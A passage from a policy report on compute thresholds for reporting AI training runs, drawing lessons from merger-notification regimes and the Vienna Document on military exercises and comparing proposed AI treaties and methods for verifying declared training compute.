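A developer below a compute threshold has a similar reason to say little publicly, because it risks being designated. Thresholds can therefore reduce the information available about the models below them.

The merger research would be very hard to repeat for AI. Wollmann used a commercial database of both exempt and reported mergers, which could include the exempt ones because a change of ownership usually becomes known even when the price does not. Nobody has such a list of training runs. A developer's accounts may show its annual spending on computing, but that total includes thousands of experiments and the cost of serving customers, so subtracting the known runs would not reveal the unknown ones.

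### Britain's briefing papers

Merger notification in Britain is generally voluntary, even for large deals. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate any merger that meets its tests of turnover or market share. It normally has four months from when a merger is both complete and public to refer it for a full inquiry. A company that doesn't want to prepare a full notification can send a short briefing paper explaining why the merger should cause no concern. The CMA may ask for more information, open an investigation or reply that it has no further questions. The CMA can still act after such a reply if, for example, customers complain.

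This would be a good model for voluntary notice of a training run. The paper is short, and the company gets an answer, which the AI Act does not guarantee to a developer that writes about a run below 10^25 FLOP. Companies also have a reason to write, because the CMA watches the press for mergers it hasn't been told about and can order the companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates. At worst, a company that stayed silent may have to sell what it bought.

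An AI authority could easily copy the CMA's practice of accepting a paper from merging companies and answering it, but making silence risky for developers would be harder. Competitors, customers and business journalists help the CMA discover mergers. A training run of a few weeks in a rented data centre is not publicly announced, and customers have nothing to complain about until the developer releases the model.

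### Calling in small deals, and the Illumina judgment

Several EU countries, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, let their competition authorities "call in" a merger below the national threshold, or order the companies to notify it. In 2024 Italy called in the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips, and asked the European Commission to review it. The Commission approved the deal that December.

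The Commission had earlier tried to reach such mergers without a new law. In March 2021 it published guidance encouraging national authorities to refer mergers to it even when they fell below national thresholds. It then reviewed Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina was an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test for cancer. The deal was worth more than $7 billion but fell below every European threshold, because those thresholds were based mainly on turnover and Grail had no sales in Europe. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it during the review.

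On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review Illumina's merger with Grail, because a national authority could not refer a merger that it had no right to examine under its own law. The court also stressed that companies must be able to tell easily whether they have to notify a deal. The Commission withdrew its decisions, but Illumina had already separated from Grail.

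Grail resembles an efficient AI model in that it was important despite scoring low on the measure the law used. The legal position is different, because the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have a weaker case for demanding notice of a model that a company used only internally, because the argument that the Act covers such models depends heavily on a recital. The judgment suggests that the court may not accept a broad reading of the rules merely because it would fill a gap. Voluntary notice avoids this risk, because an authority needs no special power to receive it.

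### Reports on every acquisition by a large platform

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires certain buyers to report acquisitions of any size. It applies to "gatekeepers", large platform companies designated by the European Commission, such as Alphabet, Apple and Meta. A gatekeeper must tell the Commission before it completes the purchase of any company that provides digital services or enables the collection of data. It must give the deal's value, the turnover of the companies involved and the number of users. The Commission passes this information to national authorities and publishes a yearly list of the acquisitions.

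An Article 14 report doesn't start a review by itself. Since the Illumina judgment, the Commission can normally review a small merger only if a national authority with the right to examine it refers it. The reporting duty and the call-in powers therefore depend on each other, because an authority must know about a deal before it can call it in.

An AI law could similarly require large frontier developers to report all their training, but the volume of reports would be a problem. Wollmann says the FTC's 2020 order revealed more than 1,000 unreported acquisitions, or about 20 a year for each of the five companies. A large developer may start more than 20 experiments in a day, so the law would need a minimum size for reportable runs.

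In 2021 the American FTC also went back to requiring companies that had misused mergers to get its approval, for at least ten years, for later deals in the same markets, including deals below the threshold. An AI authority could similarly require a developer that had hidden or miscounted a large run to report every substantial run for a fixed period.

### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement, but not a treaty, among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). These include Russia, the United States and almost every European country. A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 pieces of artillery, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, it must also invite the other states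 to send observers.

States agreed to these rules because preparations for an attack can look like an exercise. If Belarus tells Poland six weeks ahead that 10,000 troops will gather near the border and then go home, Poland has less reason to panic when they arrive. If the troops stay longer than announced, it has more reason to worry. Notice of a training run serves the same purpose when it lets a testing institute compare a developer's actions with its stated plans.

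The agreement has an exception for snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, a state has to give notice of these only when they begin. The equivalent in an AI law would be an exception for training runs that developers decide on at short notice, and they could easily abuse it.

### Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus held the exercise Zapad 2017 from 14 to 20 September. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks the total down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 Russians in Russia. According to NATO (2017), they also declared about 250 tanks and 200 rocket and artillery systems, which were below the equipment thresholds for observers.

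Belarus expected 10,200 troops on its territory, so it had to give notice, and it did so on 2 August, 43 days ahead, according to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus*. The dispute was therefore about the higher threshold. Being below it made a practical difference. EUobserver reported that Russia invited only three NATO experts for two one-day visits.

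Outside estimates were all higher than the official figure. *Zapad-2017: Why Do the Numbers Matter?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, matched the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on Russian territory to a tank regiment of 1,950 troops, a motorised rifle regiment of 2,525 and a reconnaissance battalion of 236. This put about 4,700 troops in Russia, compared with the official 2,500, and raised the total to at least 14,900. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* included an open-source estimate of about 48,000. RUSI's *Zapad-2017: Moscow's Rules* reached 65,000 to 70,000 by adding Russian units from the Baltic coast to the Kola Peninsula. NATO's figure was 100,000.

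These numbers differ so much largely because the analysts counted different things. Russia usually holds other exercises nearby at the same time and says they come under separate commands, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. It also moves troops well before the declared dates and keeps them in the field afterwards. Counting only the declared exercise gives a figure near RUSI's 14,900, while including all the related activity gives a much higher one.

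Russia and Belarus probably exceeded 13,000 troops, since even RUSI's narrow count was 1,900 higher. The highest estimates were probably too high. Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* rejected both the official figure and the estimate of 100,000, and Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) said the true number was almost certainly below the first Western reports.

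RUSI's method resembles the check Belfield proposed for training runs, in which the recipient compares a company's figures with one another. The method works well for armies because analysts know roughly how many soldiers serve in a Russian tank regiment. For a training run, the number of chips and the running time would give a similar estimate, but outsiders rarely know either. Armies also move by rail and road, where bystanders can photograph them, and rival governments watch them by satellite. Even so, outside estimates for Zapad ranged from 14,900 to 100,000 troops. Analysts have far less evidence about a training run, so they are unlikely to be able to tell 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26.

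The way Russia divided its exercises has a closer parallel in AI. The Vienna Document counts the troops in one activity under a single operational command, so a state can stay below the thresholds by giving parts of an exercise different commanders. Graef (2025) points out in *From crisis to strategy* that NATO's multinational exercises also often stay below the thresholds, sometimes on purpose, because the rules assume that each exercise takes place in one country. A developer could likewise divide training between projects or companies, so it matters whether a law counts all the compute used to train the finished model.

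### Voluntary notice of smaller exercises

After the Cold War, armies shrank and held smaller exercises. Few of these reached the 9,000-troop threshold for notification, so the number of notices fell steeply. Several states proposed lower thresholds, but the OSCE decides by consensus, which they could not get. In October 2005 the chair of its security forum instead encouraged any state with no notifiable exercise that year to give notice of one smaller exercise.

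The OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012) turned this request into a commitment. A state with no activity above the thresholds in a calendar year must give notice of one major exercise below them. States choose the exercise "at their own discretion", guided by its military significance, and the notice follows much the same rules as for larger exercises.

States did respond, and Graef found that the great majority of notices since 2005 have been either voluntary or made under the 2012 decision. Even in quiet years, when there would otherwise have been very few notices, officials went on preparing, sending and reading them, and neighbours learned something about one another's military training.

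The notices gave much less protection against a state with something to hide. A state that held ten exercises of 8,000 troops in a year could report the least sensitive one and still keep its promise, and if it had already given notice of a large exercise, it did not have to report any of the smaller ones. The practice also did not lead to lower thresholds. Graef counts more than 100 proposed amendments to the Vienna Document since 2011, and the states adopted four minor ones.

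AI developers could copy the OSCE's 2012 decision with little effort. A developer with no run above the threshold in a given year would describe its most significant smaller run before starting it. The authority would gain a contact at each company and some practice in reading notices, which would help if the company later planned a larger run. To limit selective reporting, the rule could specify which run to report, such as the one with the most compute or the highest forecast capability. This would leave developers less discretion than the OSCE gave its members.

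### Below the threshold before the invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia and Belarus held another joint exercise, Allied Resolve, while Russian troops gathered around Ukraine. On 9 February, the day before it began, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for a detailed explanation under Chapter III of the Vienna Document, which lets a state ask about unusual military activity without showing that it exceeds 9,000 troops. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold, according to Davis in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*. Five days later Belarus and Ukraine agreed to observe each other's exercises.

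Ukraine sent Russia its own questions on 11 February. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours and did not attend the meetings that followed. By mid-February it had about 190,000 troops around Ukraine, and on 24 February they attacked, some of them from Belarus. Davis concludes that the Vienna Document helped states draw attention to the build-up but could not reverse it.

Chapter III would still be worth copying for AI. It lets a worried government ask about an activity even when the numbers are disputed or below the notification threshold, and a refusal to answer is itself informative. This worked in 2022 because satellite images had already shown the troops. An AI authority could similarly question a developer about an unusual purchase of computing power or a rumour of a very capable small model, but it would usually have much weaker evidence that there was anything to ask about.

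The Vienna Document remains in force. Russia stopped implementing it in January 2022, at first citing the pandemic, and withdrew in practice that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Russia has also blocked its regular updates since 2016. Most other members still exchange information and inspect one another's forces, so the system now works best among states that have little reason to fear each other.

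Belarus still sends some notices by choice. In February 2025 it told the other states the purpose, dates and size of a snap exercise, as BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document* (2025) reported, though the exercise had already begun.

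## Proposals with a lower reporting line, and how reports could be checked

Several proposed international agreements on AI have two thresholds, as the Vienna Document does for military exercises. The agreements would ban training runs above the upper threshold and require a licence, registration or monitoring for runs between the two. Depending on where the lower threshold is set, an authority would learn of many runs that developers don't have to report today, but it would still have to check what developers told it.

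### How far apart the figures are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for training compute. The most detailed is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Miotti and colleagues (2025) proposed a licensing system, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example of a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a single ceiling.

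| Proposal | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Duty above it | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 10^24 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | Licence | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | Registration with a US agency | 10^27 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | None | 10^25 |

The 9 × 10^24 FLOP model from earlier examples would be at nine times the limit in Scher's treaty, but its developer would not have to report it under the Miotti and Aguirre proposals. Anthropic's planned January run would exceed all four limits if Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is right.

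The figures differ so much partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. MIRI admits this in a post explaining its choice, and concludes that the limit should be cautious. Its team set the ban slightly below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because they expected training methods to improve before any treaty took effect. They chose 10^22 FLOP for the lower threshold because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless.

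In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil recommended a cap of 10^24 and a lower, unspecified threshold above which companies would have to show evidence of safety. Miotti's later cap is a thousand times higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists further suggestions from 10^21 to 10^25.

### A run between the two thresholds

Suppose a company in a country that has joined Scher's treaty wants to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

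6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed would need about 11 days. The treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility the government has declared, so the authorities already know where the chips are.

Before the run starts, the company's government must report it to the treaty's technical agency. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. The agency's staff can examine the data on site under supervision, and the agency can refuse the run if the company does not give them enough access.

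American and Chinese inspectors then go to the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before training begins, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The article on training sets no deadline for their answer, so one country could delay a rival's run indefinitely.

During the 11 days, the company can make small changes that the agency approved in advance, but it must report each one. The agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying abilities, it can order a pause. It can also obtain the finished model, and the treaty provides for tests of models in this range.

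The company may then want to add 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total would be only 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but the treaty separately bans post-training runs above 10^23. Scher and colleagues say they meant this limit for models that existed before the treaty, many of which anyone can download. But their definition of post-training covers any training after pretraining, so the company would probably need an exemption.

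This is far more than a European notice requires. The developer would have to show its code and data to an agency that shares information about declared runs with two governments, at least one of them foreign. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but they accept that verification could leak secrets.

### What a lower threshold gains, and what it only moves

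The lower threshold for monitoring makes the ban much harder to evade. If the treaty only banned training runs above 10^24, outsiders would struggle to tell a company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^23 from one that continued to 2 × 10^24. Because monitoring starts at 10^22, inspectors would be watching both runs from the start. They would also see companies' training methods, which would help the agency decide when to lower the ban's threshold.

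But the lower threshold has the same problem. A run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP needs no report, and 16 H100s at half speed could finish it in about 13 days. The treaty also sets its limits per training run and does not clearly add successive runs together, so a company might improve one model through many small rounds. The lower threshold does give the authority a margin, because an unreported model would have to be about a hundred times more efficient than usual to match one trained at the limit of the ban.

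A lower threshold of 10^25, as in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals, would cover more runs than California's law does, but it would not make runs just below the EU's threshold any more visible.

How many developers a lower threshold would affect is uncertain, but counts of published models give some idea.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Published models |
|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | The first, xAI's Grok-3, appeared in February 2025; about 30 projected by the start of 2027 |
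| At least 10^25 | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more possible |
| Above 10^24 | Between 50 and 100 by mid-2025 |
| Above 10^23 | At least 324 by May 2025 |

The figures for 10^26 and 10^23 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the figures for 10^25 come from its list of the largest models. The figure for 10^24 comes from Scher and colleagues. There is no comparable count for 10^22. All these figures are too low as a measure of an authority's work, because they leave out models that companies never disclosed, and Epoch AI generally counts a model and its later versions as one.

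Lowering a threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would therefore have covered about ten times as many models in 2025. The EU's AI Office, with about 40 people working on safety, could read 300 short notices a year and discover developers it had not known about, but it could not send inspectors to 300 runs. A low threshold is practical for a brief notice, though approving each run in person makes sense only for governments that have decided to stop most large-scale training.

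### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined these problems for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. The study does not represent the Commission's position. They recommended an EU threshold of 10^26 so that the authority could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and rely on designation to cover capable smaller ones. Kaplan's disclosure has since weakened their case for that threshold.

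Erben and colleagues describe when a developer knows the size of a run, which is useful for timing advance notice. Three to 12 months before training, when the developer plans its infrastructure, it knows the most compute it could use but little about the model. It settles the design one to three months ahead, and small experiments two to six weeks ahead make the compute estimate fairly reliable. It commits the chips in the last two weeks. Erben and colleagues thought a legal duty should generally begin in those last two weeks, although their summary also suggests a first notice three to four weeks before training. A voluntary notice could come months earlier, because a developer that later changed its plans would not have broken any rule.

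They recommended that the notice include the number and type of chips, how fully the developer expects to use them, the shortest and longest time the run is likely to take, and the model's basic design. The Commission's guidelines ask for less, but an authority needs these details to check the estimate. The study divides such checks into three groups. The maturity ratings below combine its judgements with those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

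| Purpose | Method | Evidence needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a declared amount | Compare separate estimates | Chips and running time; parameters and tokens; energy use | Usable now |
| Check a declared amount | Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours, network layout, data traffic | Technically usable now; legal access uncertain |
| Find undeclared runs | Identify large cloud customers | Identity, owners, purpose, chip-hours | Possible soon, if providers cooperate |
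| Find undeclared runs | Map large clusters | Chip sales, permits, satellite images, power use | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones |
| Both | Infer compute from test scores | A model to test and comparable models of known compute | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Both | Protect whistleblowers | Employees' reports and documents | EU legal protection exists |
| Both | Monitoring built into chips | Tamper-resistant logs, inspections, chip tracking | Needs years of development |

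### Checking a declared amount

The simplest check compares an estimate of training compute based on hardware with one based on parameters and tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Estimates based on hardware and on parameters can differ by up to a factor of two even when the developer reports accurately, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. An authority could therefore catch very large errors, but not a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP after using 1.5 × 10^25.

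Electricity records provide a third estimate. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so a three-week run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP should use about 5,000 megawatt-hours. If the meter recorded twice that, the authority could ask what else the chips were used for. However, as with Belfield's comparisons, a developer could pass this check by falsifying every figure consistently.

The AI Act lets the AI Office use this method below 10^25 too. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model's compute, training time and energy use, and to provide this information on request. But the AI Office can only request it for models it already knows about.

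Cloud providers' records are better evidence because they come from another company. Providers already log customers' chip use for billing, and an authority can multiply the chip-hours by the chips' speed to get an upper limit on the size of a run. This works less well when the developer owns its data centres, is closely tied to the provider, or splits the work among several providers. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggested that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof. A developer giving notice of a run below the threshold could do the same after the run finished.

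### Looking for undeclared runs

To find an undeclared training run, an authority must first find the computers used for it. It could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. A customer could still rent a small amount of computing power from each of several companies, so the companies would have to combine their records to detect this.

It could also map large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellite images reveal most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Only one public analysis supports the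 10,000 figure. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site would be harder to find if its developer deliberately hid it.

The treaty with the lowest thresholds would therefore be the hardest to enforce. A thousand H100s at half speed could exceed Scher's 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban in a little over three weeks, in a building that satellites would probably not pick out. The same chips would take about seven months to complete a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An authority that finds a site still has to work out whether the chips are being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or do something else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

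Scher and colleagues would try to account for all the chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten show that this is a long way off. Of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner and located the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

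### Checks that serve both purposes

An authority can estimate how much compute a model's training probably used from the model's test scores, whether or not the developer reported it. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose training compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24, so the method would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate compute for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they run.

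An unusually efficient model would look like one whose developer had understated the compute, as in Belfield's comparisons, and either possibility would justify a closer look. The method cannot reveal a model that the company never lets outsiders test. An employee could report such a model, but an authority cannot count on one coming forward.

Chips that recorded their own work would provide much stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

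A voluntary notice supplies the figures needed to check a declared amount of compute, but it gives no assurance about undeclared runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s gives notice of three runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in one quarter, and an authority confirms every figure. If the chips run at half their peak speed, those runs used about 7 per cent of what they could do that quarter. The rest could have served customers or trained another 40 models of the same size. To rule out undeclared training, the authority would need to know what all the company's chips were doing, including any it had not mentioned.

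### Falling compute needs and movable thresholds

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of Scher's treaty, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI through compute limits. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. At the slower rate, the hundredfold margin between the treaty's two thresholds would last about four years, and at the faster rate less than 14 months. After that, developers could reach, without reporting anything, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP. Companies may also learn to train one model across many small sites, or find a new approach that needs far less compute. If training eventually needed only a single consumer chip, compute limits would probably become unworkable.

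The usual reply is that authorities can revise the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts do this regularly, using broad capability tests. If a new model used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match results that had previously taken 10^25, the experts would cut a 10^25 threshold to about a quarter, or lower to allow for errors in the tests. Scher's treaty lets the head of its technical agency change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

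Erben and colleagues considered tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year, which would help an authority plan its work. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, whereas covering efficient models would require lowering it. After a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, it would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 and exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. Erben and colleagues preferred a permanent expert body that could respond to new evidence, which their summary combined with reviews twice a year.

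Revising the threshold works better for gradual efficiency gains than for a sudden advance such as the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own. The experts would learn from capability tests that the threshold was too high only after somebody had trained the model. Each reduction also brings in smaller facilities, which are harder to find. A run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP spread over three weeks needs fewer than 3,000 H100s, well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

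Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well, which is far more intrusive than a reporting rule. They need this restriction because their treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and one missed run could defeat it. Barnett accepts that a system based mainly on reporting or legal liability may not need such comprehensive monitoring. An authority that only wants to know what most developers are building can use a threshold that misses some runs, as long as it does not treat the reports as a complete list.
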